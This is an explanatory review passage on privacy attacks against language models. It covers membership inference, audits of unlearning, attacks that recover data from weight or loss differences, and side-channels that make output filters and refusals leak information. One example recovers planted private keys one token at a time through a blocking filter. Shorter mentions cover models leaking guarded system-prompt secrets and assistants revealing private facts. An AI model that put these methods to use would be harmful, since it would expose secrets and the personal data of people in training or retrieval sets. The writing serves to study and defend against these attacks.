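The experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images. The researchers picked one image as the target and added 256 altered versions of it to the training set. They based the test on an attack in which each altered version is similar enough to the target to count as its duplicate, but not similar enough to the other versions to count as a duplicate of them. Deduplication therefore removes almost all of the altered versions if the target is in the data, and none of them if it is absent. Datasets that differed by one image before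 deduplication differed by 256 images by the time DP-SGD started.

The researchers trained 128 models using DP-SGD, with or without the target in the training data, and set δ to 0.00001. They then tried to tell from each model whether its training data had included the altered images. The attack's rates of correct detections and false alarms correspond to p and q in the inequalities above, so the researchers could use them to calculate a lower bound on the true ε.

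| ε according to the analysis of DP-SGD | Minimum ε of the whole system |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 | 17 |
| 3 | 22 |

The analysis of DP-SGD was correct for the data given to DP-SGD but didn't cover the data the developer originally collected. By the rule for groups of entries, changing 256 images could raise an ε of 1 to as much as 256, so the measured values are well within the theoretical limit.

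The exact figures may be unreliable. An ε of 22 corresponds to a factor of more than three billion, which nobody could observe by counting successes and failures among 128 models, so the estimate presumably relies on assumptions about how the attack's scores are distributed. The attacker also had to plant 256 specially designed images, so the experiment shows what a determined attacker could achieve rather than what happens with ordinary data. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication, because leaving duplicates in poses a greater privacy risk than removing them.

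A name filter built from the training data can cause the same kind of failure without planted images. A single record can determine whether a name is on the list, and anyone can check whether it is by asking about the person.

### Training that reduces the need for a list

Differential privacy may be more useful earlier, during training. If a model never learns facts that appear in only a few training documents, its developer has less reason to block questions about the people in those documents.

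Google tested this approach at scale with VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model. *VaultGemma* (2025), the technical report, describes it as the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. The model's privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10^(−10). The protected entry is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

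This is a fairly strong guarantee for someone whose details appear in only one such sequence. Apart from a tiny allowance for δ, nothing the model produces can raise the odds that the sequence was in the training data by more than a factor of about 7.4. For someone who appears in three sequences, the combined ε is 6 and the factor is about 400. Google's sampling could also include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate entry under the guarantee.

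The researchers prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It reproduced none of them exactly or nearly exactly, whereas every earlier Gemma model reproduced some. This test would not detect a fact that the model had learned and could state in other words.

The guarantee also does not cover the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Google built it without differential privacy, and tokenizers can preserve traces of the text used to build them. Debenedetti and colleagues recovered the usernames of individual Reddit users from the vocabulary of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model.

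Differential privacy made VaultGemma much less accurate. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of about the same size. The technical report puts VaultGemma's overall usefulness at about the level of ordinary models from five years earlier. Google Research's announcement, *VaultGemma*, adds that the noise makes training less stable and requires much larger batches and more computation. Each training step used an average of about 518,000 sequences.

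Developers can reduce these drawbacks by applying differential privacy only to later stages of training. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026), a talk by a Google engineer, describes using it to protect a company's own data when the company adapts an existing model. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports performance comparable to ordinary training at the stage where a model learns which replies people prefer. But its guarantee covers people's preferences, and neither approach protects the text from which the model first learned. The VaultGemma report points out that a model may already have memorised personal details before these later stages, and that private training afterwards does not remove them.

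A model that has not learned a fact may also make one up. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had several models write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against Wikipedia. On scientific topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 XL scored 39.1%, although it dates from 2019 and the Wikipedia articles were all written after 2020. Differences in design and training data may explain part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 1B. But Gemma 2 2B, which had the same training data as VaultGemma and about twice as many parameters, also scored about 50%.

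In a more controlled test, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, and varied how often each fact appeared. Without added noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass for the model to learn it, and at ε = 13 or below the model did not learn even those facts. The test used only five facts at each frequency, so the thresholds are rough.

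These results suggest that private training would keep a model from learning most facts about obscure people, though the model might still learn facts about celebrities that appear in thousands of documents. They also suggest that the model would make more false statements about obscure people. Private training could therefore reduce the number of names a model refuses in order to protect true but sensitive facts, but increase the number it refuses because of complaints about false statements, such as the murder story about the man in Norway. Ramesh and colleagues did not test whether further training could teach these models to express uncertainty or decline to answer, which might reduce such complaints.

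## How much an outsider can infer when the model does not refuse

A model's answers about someone can also reveal that it has learned about them. The simplest test, which anyone can run, is to quiz the model about a little-known person, much as Liu and colleagues quizzed theirs to draw up their list. A high score suggests that the training data included text about that person, unless the chatbot looked up the answers on the web. A refusal removes this evidence, though it may provide evidence of another kind.

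Asking the model about a person works less well when it has learned only a little about them, or when its developer has trained it to give some other answer. Researchers have developed statistical tests for both cases.

### Tests based on the loss

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on a text measures how badly it predicts that text. For a text of n tokens,

loss = −(1/n) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token n)]

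where each probability takes the earlier tokens into account. If the model gives every correct token a 50% chance, the loss is 0.69. If it gives each a 10% chance, the loss is 2.3. Training lowers the loss on the training text, so the simplest form of membership inference calls a text a member of the training set if the loss is below some threshold.

This test is weak because some sentences are easy to predict even for a model that was not trained on them. Attackers can correct for this by training many reference models of the same design on random halves of a pool of text, so that about half of the models are trained on the sentence in question. They then check which group's losses the target model's loss resembles more. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, fits a bell curve to each group's losses. It then takes the heights of the two curves at the target model's loss and divides the height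 for the models trained on the sentence by the height for the others. The result multiplies the odds that the sentence was in the target model's training set, just as p/q multiplies the odds that a name is on a list.

Suppose the average loss on a sentence is 2.0 among reference models that saw it and 2.1 among those that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. A loss of 1.95 on the target model then raises the odds that it saw the sentence by a factor of 2.7. If the average among models that did not see the sentence were 2.3, the factor would be about 400.

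Larger gaps are common in classifiers like those Shokri and colleagues attacked, because developers train them on small datasets and reuse the same records many times. A large language model usually sees a document once, among trillions of tokens, and one document changes the loss very little. Texts also overlap far more than hospital records do. A sentence that was never in the training set may closely resemble one that was, which blurs the difference that *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and other papers try to measure. Hardly anyone can afford to train dozens of large language models as references.

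Most of these tests did little better than chance when researchers removed differences in date and topic between members and non-members. Researchers usually score the tests by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a more member-like score than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Several earlier papers reported about 0.8, but their non-members were texts written after the model's training cutoff, so a test could score well by picking up differences in date and topic.

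### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

Those failures left open whether the attacks were too weak or there was little to find. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried to settle this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by running a strong attack, LiRA, with 128 reference models for each target. They trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters on web text.

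When the models were trained once on each text, with the amount of data developers normally use, the attack did better than chance. Its highest AUC was 0.699, against a model with 85 million parameters. Against the largest model, with about a billion parameters, the AUC was 0.553. The scores did not rise or fall steadily with model size, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

The attack worked better when the model was trained on its data twice. Against a model with 44 million parameters, it had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over the data. When Hayes and colleagues trained the same design on half the data for two passes, the AUC rose to 0.744. They also found no correlation between how easily the attack identified a text and how easily they could extract it from the model. A model may therefore reproduce a text even if the attack fails to identify it.

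A test with an AUC near 0.7 gives weak evidence about any one text. If the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, a test that wrongly flags 1% of non-members would correctly flag only about 6% of members. The refusals in the earlier example, with p = 0.95 and q = 0.01, identify 95% of listed names with the same 1% false-positive rate, and would have an AUC of 0.97 as a test of who is on the list. Being on the list is different from being in the training data, but if the list came from that data, a refusal also reveals training membership, far more reliably than the best attack on the loss.

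#### Exposure and fame

Most of this work treats membership as yes or no, although a sentence can appear in web data once or ten thousand times. In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) used two model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia, whose developers have published the training text. A public index shows exactly how many times any sentence occurs in each collection.

The sentences came from the middle of six well-known novels. To make most of the non-members, Nik Khah replaced one word of a sentence with a near-synonym and checked that the result appeared nowhere in the collection. A loss test on a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model scored an AUC of 0.60. Among these sentences, more copies did not raise the score, which was 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies and 0.57 for those with 100 to 999. The test scored 0.83 on twelve famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies.

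Famous lines may be easy to predict for reasons other than the number of copies, so Nik Khah compared the same sentences in two model families, OLMo and Pythia, whose training data contained different numbers of copies. A typical sentence from *Moby Dick* appeared about 100 times in OLMo's data and 10 times in Pythia's, while one from the Sherlock Holmes stories appeared 5 times in OLMo's and 14 times in Pythia's. If the number of copies matters, the family trained on more copies of a sentence should predict it with lower loss. Across 747 sentences, each compared only with others from the same book, the rank correlation between the difference in copies and the difference in loss was −0.08 for models with about 7 billion parameters and −0.07 for those with about 13 billion, where −1 would be a perfect relation. The difference in copies accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the loss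 difference.

This method cannot be used on the famous lines because all of them were more common in OLMo's data, by broadly similar factors. The loss test worked well at only one level of repetition, and at that level exposure could not be distinguished from fame.

Nik Khah also showed that a test can easily appear to detect training data when it is measuring something else. The models preferred the original sentence to its edited version in more than 90% of pairs, mostly because the author had chosen a better word. The preference was about equally strong whether the original had appeared once or a hundred times in training. Replacing the edited famous lines with newly written modern sentences, while keeping the same members, raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.94, although with so few lines the difference could be chance.

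A loss test on text about people would have the same problem, because few sentences about a private individual have a thousand copies on the web. Many sentences about a head of state may have that many copies, but an outsider can conclude without a statistical test that a model's training data mentions that person.

These results may not hold for larger models, which memorise more. When the famous lines were included, the preference for original sentences grew with the number of copies in the largest model tested, which has 13 billion parameters, but not in the two smaller ones. Nik Khah calls this the first crack in the argument, though the finding depends heavily on twelve sentences.

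A loss test also requires a candidate text close to the wording in the model's training data, whereas checking for a refusal requires only a name.

### What unlearning is supposed to achieve

The position changes once a developer has tried to remove something. The usual ideal is a model that behaves like one trained from scratch without the removed data. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, state it as a condition on any measurement m and any collection of text D:

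m(unlearned model, D) ≈ m(retrained model, D)

Retraining a large model for each request would cost far too much, so developers use approximate methods and researchers check how close they come.

Ideally, a model would answer questions about a person as if it had been retrained without that person's data. The retrained model would treat the name like any other unfamiliar name. Its answer might be a guess, a description of someone else or a statement that it has no information. A special refusal falls short of this ideal because the retrained model would not have produced it.

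A model can also forget too much. One common measure, PrivLeak, takes the AUC of a test that tries to tell the removed texts from texts the model never saw, and compares it with the AUC of the same test on a retrained model:

PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

An outsider can use a difference from the retrained model's score in either direction. If the retrained model scores 0.5, an unlearned model that scores 0.6 has a PrivLeak of +20%, because the removed texts are still unusually easy for it to predict. A model that scores 0.35 has a PrivLeak of −30%, because those texts are unusually hard for it to predict.

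#### How TOFU tests for it

TOFU, a benchmark that Maini and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes the comparison with a retrained model practical. It consists of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors, so the researchers know that no model had been trained on information about them before. They fine-tune one model on all the authors and then make it unlearn some of them. They fine-tune a second model only on the remaining authors, and this serves as the retrained model.

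For each question about a removed author, the benchmark calculates a truth ratio, which compares the probability the model assigns to several wrong answers with the probability it assigns to a paraphrase of the right one. It then applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to the truth ratios of the two models. A small p-value means that the models are distinguishable, and the benchmark counts a large one as successful forgetting.

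Passing the test is weaker evidence than it may seem. The smallest task removes two authors, with 20 questions about each, and with those 40 questions the test does not reliably detect a gap smaller than about 30 percentage points at the usual 5% level. With 400 questions, that threshold falls to about 10 points. The test also measures the probabilities of prepared answers, not what the model writes when asked, so a model could in principle pass while visibly refusing.

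The method also depends on having the second model. In *Eraserhead at SVELA*, Berta and Cerquitelli list the expense of retrained baselines and poor reliability for individual samples among the main problems of current evaluations. They worked on a benchmark that tests whether a model has kept, forgotten or never learned about particular identities, which is close to what an outsider wants to know about a named person.

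#### Who the averages leave out

In most evaluations, the data to remove is chosen at random and the results are averaged. Wei and colleagues argue that this hides the risk to people whose data is unusual. Their example is the Enron emails, a collection of about 535,000 messages that researchers often use to study privacy. The Houston area code appears 135,307 times in the collection, while the code for Allentown, Pennsylvania, appears once. A random sample will almost never include the Allentown number.

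They therefore replaced only the area code in each email chosen for removal, using the rarest one. They trained a model on the altered emails, made it unlearn them, and compared the leakage with that from the original emails. They repeated this kind of test with six unlearning methods, three membership tests, three datasets and two models. In most combinations, the rare details leaked at least 20% more.

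This finding is about models after unlearning, and it does not show that an ordinary model's loss reveals rare records to the same degree. But it does concern the people most likely to want their data removed, since a private individual's details are rare almost by definition.

Du and colleagues found a larger gap between the average and the worst case. They fine-tuned two small models to classify comments by the writer's age or income, and deliberately mislabelled some comments. A model can't derive a wrong label from general knowledge, so if it produces one, it was probably trained on that example. In one test of a standard unlearning method, an audit with ordinary examples identified only 1.6% of the removed texts at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. With the mislabelled examples, it identified 17%. In some settings the figure was over 70%. Retraining removed the traces. The audit requires many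 reference models, so it shows what a well-equipped attacker could infer from small classifiers, and is weaker evidence of what a chatbot's users could infer.

### Finding the one removed answer

In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) tested whether an outsider can identify the substitute answers a model gives instead of refusing. They used a framework called Forensic Unlearning Membership Attacks (FUMA). *FUMA*, a manuscript of the same study by Mou, Deepak and colleagues, describes the experiments in detail.

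The study used 258 unlearned versions of Llama-2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta. In the standard setting, each version had unlearned a single question-answer pair. Some pairs were about TOFU's fictional authors, and others came from RWKU, a benchmark of facts about 200 real public figures. The training pushed the model away from the original answer while keeping its other answers intact. It took 600 passes before the model reliably gave a different but plausible answer.

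The attacker then received five questions and had to pick the one the model had unlearned. In the harder version, all five were about the same person. The main results come from 101 of the models.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Correct, questions on any topic | Correct, same topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | nothing | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-4 reads the answers | text of the replies | 22.5% | 22.5% |
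| Highest loss on the question | probabilities | 19.8% | 14.8% |
| Best loss over several sampled answers | probabilities | 22.7% | 20.7% |
| Size of the gradient | weights | 40.5% | 34.6% |
| Gradient ratio between added and original layers | weights and knowledge of the added layers | 99% | 99% |

The text revealed almost nothing, because a result of 22.5% is well within what chance would produce in a sample of this size. The loss was no more informative.

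An outsider with access to the model's weights could identify nearly all of the unlearned questions. The gradient for a question measures how strongly the loss would respond to small changes in each weight. Unlearning raises the loss on one question without changing it on similar questions, which Mou and colleagues compare to a sharp bump in a landscape. The loss on an unlearned question may not stand out, because some questions that were never unlearned are also hard for the model, but the slope around it is unusually steep, so its gradient is large.

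The successful version of the attack also exploits the unlearning method, LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small layers added alongside them. The attacker divides the size of the gradient in the added layers by its size in the rest of the model. Even with 1,000 candidate questions, the attack was right 98% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. In another test, the attacker had only a set of topics instead of a short list of questions. The attack ranked the topics, kept the top three and then ranked their questions. It found the right question among 2,878 in 90% of 30 models.

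More thorough unlearning made the target stand out more. When the researchers removed 20 pairs on one topic instead of a single pair, the target's lead over the next candidate in the attack grew about twentyfold. Running the unlearning for longer had a similar effect.

#### What the two headline figures leave open

The 99% figure applies when the attacker can tell the added layers from the original ones. Developers often merge the two before releasing a model, and the attacker can then no longer use that distinction. Gradients from the original layers alone identified the target 33% of the time, which is better than chance. Mou and colleagues did not test models whose developers had changed all the weights.

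The 22.5% figure has the opposite limitation, because GPT-4 had to judge which answer looked like a substitute. Most of the models had unlearned facts about fictional authors, which GPT-4 had no obvious way to check. An outsider who knew the correct answers could spot a wrong one, as with the false birthplaces discussed earlier, but the wrong answer might be an ordinary mistake. The experiment therefore shows only that plausible substitutes can keep people who don't know the correct answers from noticing that information was removed.

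In every test, the attacker also knew that exactly one of the candidates had been unlearned. A real outsider with a thousand names may not know whether the developer has unlearned any of them.

A model's internal activations, like its gradients, can reveal information about its training data. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) found that a simple linear classifier can still recover information about removed data from these activations, even when an unlearning method appears to have worked. Models that shared more of this information with their earlier versions were more vulnerable to known attacks that reconstruct the data.

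### Detecting that a model has unlearned anything

An outsider might first want to know whether a developer has used unlearning. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell a model's original version from its unlearned one. The classifier could often do so even from replies to questions unrelated to the removed material.

Researchers removed hazardous knowledge about biology and cyberattacks from four models, using two methods. RMU scrambles the model's internal activations when it processes the unwanted material, and NPO trains the model away from its earlier answers. The researchers then trained a classifier on replies from the original and altered versions, and tested whether it could identify which version had produced new replies. The classifier used either the text of the replies or the activations just before the model's final output.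 Random guessing would be right half the time.

Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists the accuracies by model on two pages, *Unlearning Detection on WMDP* and *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)*.

| Model | RMU, text, questions about removed material | RMU, text, unrelated exam questions | NPO, questions about removed material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 91% | 54% | over 99% |
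| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 93% | 79% | over 99% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95% | 77% | over 99% |
| Yi-34B | 94% | 96% | over 99% |

NPO was easy to detect because it damaged the models' replies in general. RMU left fewer signs in unrelated text, at least in the smallest model. Papernotes' *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, a summary of the study, reports lower detection accuracy for ordinary chat prompts (68% for LLaMA and 87% for Yi) than for exam questions. With access to the models' activations, the classifier was generally over 90% accurate on unrelated prompts too.

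These results depend heavily on the classifier's training data. When the researchers trained it only on questions about the removed material, its accuracy for LLaMA on unrelated prompts fell to between 52% and 55%. A classifier trained on LLaMA's activations also worked poorly on other models. To train the classifier, an outsider would normally need both versions of the model, or good imitations of them.

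The experiment also removed whole subjects. Removing one person's birthplace should change a model much less, and no result here shows that the model's replies to unrelated questions would reveal the removal. Even a correct detection shows only that some unlearning took place. To find out what a model had unlearned, Chen and colleagues then tested whether statistics of its output could identify individual questions from the forget set. According to Papernotes, this worked more than 70% of the time. But the unlearned models often replied to such questions incoherently rather than with convincing substitutes.

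### Comparing the model before and after

In the FUMA experiments, an attacker with only the unlearned model could infer almost nothing from its loss. When Mou and colleagues subtracted the original model's loss from the unlearned model's, the same kind of test identified the target 49% of the time instead of 20%. The subtraction removes the effect of each question's ordinary difficulty and leaves the change in loss between the two models.

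Du and colleagues built several attacks based on this idea. In the simplest, the attacker sees only a score such as the loss, compares a text's score under both versions of the model, and concludes that the developer removed the text if the score changed enough. The researchers counted how many of 64 audited texts the attacker could classify correctly while making a single mistake. The highest average was about 28, for models retrained from scratch. For the four approximate methods, the highest was about 22.

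Retraining left no detectable trace when the attacker had only the new model, but it was the most exposed method when the attacker also had the old one. The retrained model treats the removed text as unfamiliar, which makes it clearly different from the old model on that text. An attacker who also had similar data and knew the model's design could identify over 18% of removed texts with a false alarm rate below 0.1%.

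Someone with the model's weights from before and after unlearning may be able to recover the text itself. The attacker starts with a random guess, calculates how unlearning that guess would have changed the original weights, and adjusts the guess until the calculated change points in the same direction as the real one. This recovered 66% to 82% of the words for one model, depending on the unlearning method, and 15% to 47% for another. In these tests the developer had removed one text out of a thousand, and the researchers did not try this attack on retrained models.

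*Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) describes an attack on retrained models. The attacker needs the raw scores that the model gives to each possible next token, both before and after retraining. The old model's scores are used to steer the new model's output towards the patterns that retraining removed, while a filter discards unlikely tokens. In some cases this doubled the rate of successful extraction on standard benchmarks, and the attack also worked on a simulated dataset of medical diagnoses.

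These experiments make the comparison unusually clean. When a commercial developer releases a new version, it has normally changed much more than one person's data, and every other change adds noise to the difference. An update that only removes a few records is more dangerous, because whatever has changed is probably what somebody wanted removed. A developer can reduce the risk by bundling removals with larger updates, but people then have to wait for their data to be removed.

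### What different outsiders can see

An ordinary chatbot user sees only text. They can find out that the model knows a good deal about someone by asking, but they can't run the tests based on loss, which would tell them little about most private individuals anyway. If the developer has replaced an answer with a plausible false one, the user is unlikely to notice without knowing the true answer. They don't need to know the true answer to notice that the model refuses only certain names, so refusals can expose the list of names to people who could learn nothing from a false answer.

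Access to the weights helps surprisingly little in determining whether an ordinary model saw a given text once in training. It helps much more if the developer later singled that text out for removal, because hundreds of training steps aimed at one answer leave traces in the weights that a single pass over a web page does not. This matters mainly for open-weight models, since users of closed models never receive the weights.

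Someone who kept the old version of a model can infer the most, and a developer can't recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Even with a closed model, users may have saved some of the old version's replies. If the chatbot named someone's employer correctly in May and names a different one in June, the user has some reason to suspect that the developer removed the information, although a model's answers also change between updates, and sometimes between two attempts on the same day. A switch from answering to refusing, as in the earlier example of a name added to the list, is harder to explain as ordinary variation.

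## Experiments on filters that block training data from the output

A developer can also leave a trained model unchanged and block any output that matches the training data. GitHub added an optional filter of this kind to Copilot, its coding assistant, to stop it from suggesting other people's code word for word. The filter in effect uses a list that covers the whole training set instead of a few chosen people. Because the filter applies a fixed rule, an outsider can interpret a block more confidently than a refusal the model learned in training.

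### How the filter works

*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a method called memorisation-free decoding. A language model writes one token at a time. Before adding a token, the system checks whether it would complete a sequence of, for example, ten tokens that also occurs in the training data. If it would, the system chooses a different token. The text then continues differently, and the user sees no refusal message.

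Searching hundreds of gigabytes of text for every token would take too long, so the system uses a compact index called a Bloom filter. This is a long row of bits that all start at 0. For each sequence in the training data, a set of formulas picks several positions in the row, and the program changes the bits there to 1. To look up a sequence, the program checks the positions that the same formulas pick for it. If any of those bits is 0, the sequence is not in the index. If all of them are 1, it probably is, though other sequences may have set the same bits. The filter therefore matches every sequence in the index, but occasionally also matches one that isn't.

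An index of every ten-token sequence in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text, took up 40.5 gigabytes. Ippolito and colleagues reduced this to 1.6 gigabytes by storing only repeated sequences, which models are most likely to memorise.

Even a filter that catches every exact match with the training data lets close copies through. Copilot's filter blocks suggestions that share roughly 150 characters with a training example. With the filter on, Copilot would not complete a famous function from the video game *Quake*, but it did so once the researchers translated the variable names in their prompt into French. Without any such prompting, Copilot also produced close copies that passed the filter because they had different capitalization or small errors.

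### What an outsider can infer from a block

Debenedetti and colleagues showed that such a filter can reveal which text was in the training data. If the system produces a sequence, that exact sequence was not in the data, because the filter would have blocked it. This inference is certain if the filter's index contains every training sequence. If the index contains only sequences that occur at least ten times, one can conclude only that the sequence occurred fewer than ten times.

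If the system fails to produce a sequence, the filter may have blocked it, or the model may have assigned a higher probability to another continuation. Where users can turn the filter off, as in Copilot, they can give the model the beginning of a text with the filter off and, if it continues with the rest, try again with the filter on. A different continuation the second time shows that the filter blocked the original one, and so that the text was in the training data. The test is inconclusive if the model doesn't produce the text even with the filter off.

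If the filter is always on, the outsider can test whether "ABCD" is in the training data by prompting the model with "ABCD ABCD ABCD ABC". Any capable language model will continue with "D", whether or not it was trained on the sequence. If it writes something else, the filter has almost certainly blocked the "D".

If the whole training set counts as the list, a complete index makes the refusal rate p equal to 1, and repeating the sequence in the prompt brings q close to 0.

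### When GitHub collected Copilot's training data

Debenedetti and colleagues used the method to estimate when GitHub had last collected training data for Copilot. They chose tqdm, a popular, frequently updated code library, and randomly sampled changes whose code was still in the latest version. They then checked which of these pieces of code Copilot could write with the filter on.

Copilot could write all the sampled code from after October 2021, which implies that none of it was in the training data. It could also write some of the earlier code, and the researchers counted those cases as errors. GitHub has not published how the filter works, but it seems to look for approximate matches, which makes individual results less reliable. The change in October 2021 was still clear, and other OpenAI models of the time had the same cutoff.

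The experiment used a single library and public code, so it exposed no secrets. But it showed that the method works on a commercial product whose filter the researchers could not inspect.

### Recovering private keys from the filter

The researchers then simulated a permanent filter for GPT-Neo, a family of openly available language models. They built a Bloom filter from every 20-token sequence in the training data and added 1,000 OpenSSH private keys, which are long secret codes used to log in to other computers. The keys were only in the filter, not in the training data, so the models could not have memorised them.

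The attacker begins with the standard header that opens every such key file. They test every possible next token with the repeated prompt, add any token that the system fails to produce to the text, and then test the next one. This reveals the key one token at a time, so the attacker never has to guess the whole key at once.

The test was right about more than 99.9% of candidate tokens. But each step has more than 10,000 candidates, so an error rate of 0.1% would leave about ten wrong ones alongside the right one. The researchers therefore started with the tokens that are most common in random data of this kind. If a wrong token got through, the search usually reached a point where no next token fitted, and went back to try another.

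| Model | Keys recovered | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | 90.3% | 376,000 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion parameters | 90.0% | 338,000 |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | 89.8% | 344,000 |

The largest model revealed no more than one about a twentieth of its size, although larger models normally memorise more. This fits the experiment's design, in which only the filter contained the keys. Without the filter, the attacker could not have learned anything about them.

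A real attack would be harder in some ways, because an operator could notice hundreds of thousands of strange queries and a filter that looks for approximate matches would reveal less precise information. A filter that stored only repeated sequences would not reveal a key that appeared once in the training data, but it also would not stop the model from producing that key.

The same method could reveal facts about people. Someone who knew the wording of a medical note up to the diagnosis could try one disease after another and see which one the system was unable to write. This would reveal both the diagnosis and the fact that the note was in the training data.

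### Filters that compare users' queries

Some filters check what users send instead of what the model produces. An attacker may submit many slightly different versions of one image until an image classifier gets one wrong. To prevent this, a defence that Debenedetti and colleagues tested stores a fingerprint of every query and rejects new queries that closely resemble earlier ones. It compares queries from all users, because an attacker could otherwise spread the attempts over several accounts.

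Anyone can then find out whether another user has submitted a particular image by submitting it themselves. The researchers submitted 1,000 images as simulated user queries and held back another 1,000. When tested, the filter rejected every image in the first group and accepted every image in the second. In principle, the check works only once per image, because the filter then stores the attacker's copy too.

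The filter could compare each query only with the same user's earlier ones, but that would let attackers use several accounts again. The researchers suggest rejecting a query only after a randomly chosen number of similar ones, but they did not test this.

Some tools for detecting AI-written text have a similar problem. They store everything a model has written and check whether a given passage resembles any of it, so they can reveal what the model wrote for someone else.

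These rejections reveal what other users have done but nothing about training data. Similarly, a refusal based on a list drawn from requests reveals that somebody made a request.

### What carries over to blocking by name

An outsider can test a name filter in much the same way, by asking the system to repeat a sentence that contains the name. A model can repeat an unfamiliar name as easily as a famous one, so a failure can't be due to lack of knowledge. This removes a major source of stray refusals, and q should fall close to 0 if the filter blocks the name wherever it appears in the output. The test would reveal less about a model that has learned to refuse only certain questions about a person, because that model may still repeat the name.

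A block means something different when the filter contains names instead of training text.

| What the filter contains | If the output gets through | If the filter blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence in the training data | The sequence was not in the data | The sequence was almost certainly in the data |
| Names found by searching the training data | The person is not on the list but may be in the data | The person is on the list and in the data |
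| Names from people's requests | The person is not on the list but may be in the data | The person is on the list but may not be in the data |

*The table assumes that the filter never misses a match and that the outsider has ruled out other reasons for a failure.*

The experiment with private keys also depended on confirming one token at a time. An outsider can't do this with a filter that reacts only to full names, so they have to test whole names. That is hardly an obstacle, because names are much easier to guess than keys. It took about 340,000 queries to recover one key, and the same number would be enough to check as many names from a public directory once each. The outsider would learn which names are on the filter's list but nothing else about those people, because the filter contains only their names.

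### Assistants that search private documents

Many organisations use assistants that search a private collection of documents and pass what they find to a language model, which writes the answer. A refusal from such an assistant can reveal that a record exists even if the documents are not in the model's training data. If an employee asks about a colleague's disciplinary file and the assistant replies that the employee is not allowed to see it, the employee learns that the file exists.

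Web developers already know this problem. *AuthProbe* (2026) describes a tool that tests recruitment software by requesting one record the user isn't allowed to see and another that doesn't exist. If the responses differ, anyone can find out which records exist. The fix is to return the same "not found" response in both cases.

*Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) applies the same principle to AI agents that keep long-term records about their users. The paper calls the leak an existence side-channel and requires the replies for "unknown" and "withheld" to look the same. It tests its rules on 24 hand-written cases, without a real language model or search system.

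Getting a model to follow such a rule is difficult once it has received the secret. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) reports 895 trials in which someone tried to extract a protected value that was already in the model's input. The model leaked the value in 52 trials, and in 27 of those it quoted the value while declining the request. Most leaks came from a few of the nine configurations tested, and three configurations never leaked. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) observed a subtler leak in a model guarding a secret code. The model's refusal to repeat a list could confirm that the list contained a fragment of the code.

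A second program can check the assistant's replies for such hints. *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for assistants that can see a user's shared screen, includes a guard that looks for replies acknowledging the existence, category or format of hidden material. But it recognises only phrases its developers wrote in advance. When the researchers tested the guard without the system's other protections, it blocked all output in the sensitive test cases, and a user could infer from the silence that something was hidden.

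Checking permissions before the model receives anything is safer. In *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a separate component uses only labels to decide which documents the user may see, and the system then fetches their text, so the model can't reveal, even indirectly, a record it never received. If the system ranks documents by their sensitive content before checking permissions, the ranking itself may reveal something about them.

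Many current assistants seldom refuse. *MemArena* (2026) tested whether assistants with access to someone's personal history would withhold private facts from people who shouldn't receive them. The models had no explicit rules about individual facts. When the researchers gave them the relevant record directly, the models refused in only 2 of 1,095 cases and revealed the secret in 75% to 99% of them, depending on the model. Assistants that had to search for the record leaked less, mainly because they often failed to find it.

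#### When "I don't know" suggests that a document is absent

An assistant's ordinary answers can also reveal which documents it has. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an attack that uses natural-sounding questions the assistant can answer correctly only if it has a particular document. In *Five Queries Are Enough*, Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026) developed a version that needs only five questions per document.

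The attacker already has a copy of the document and wants to know whether the assistant's collection includes it. They write questions about different parts of the document and add a short summary to each, so the assistant's search will find the document. A question scores one point if the document supports at least one statement in the answer, and loses a point if the assistant replies that it doesn't know. A high average suggests the document is in the collection.

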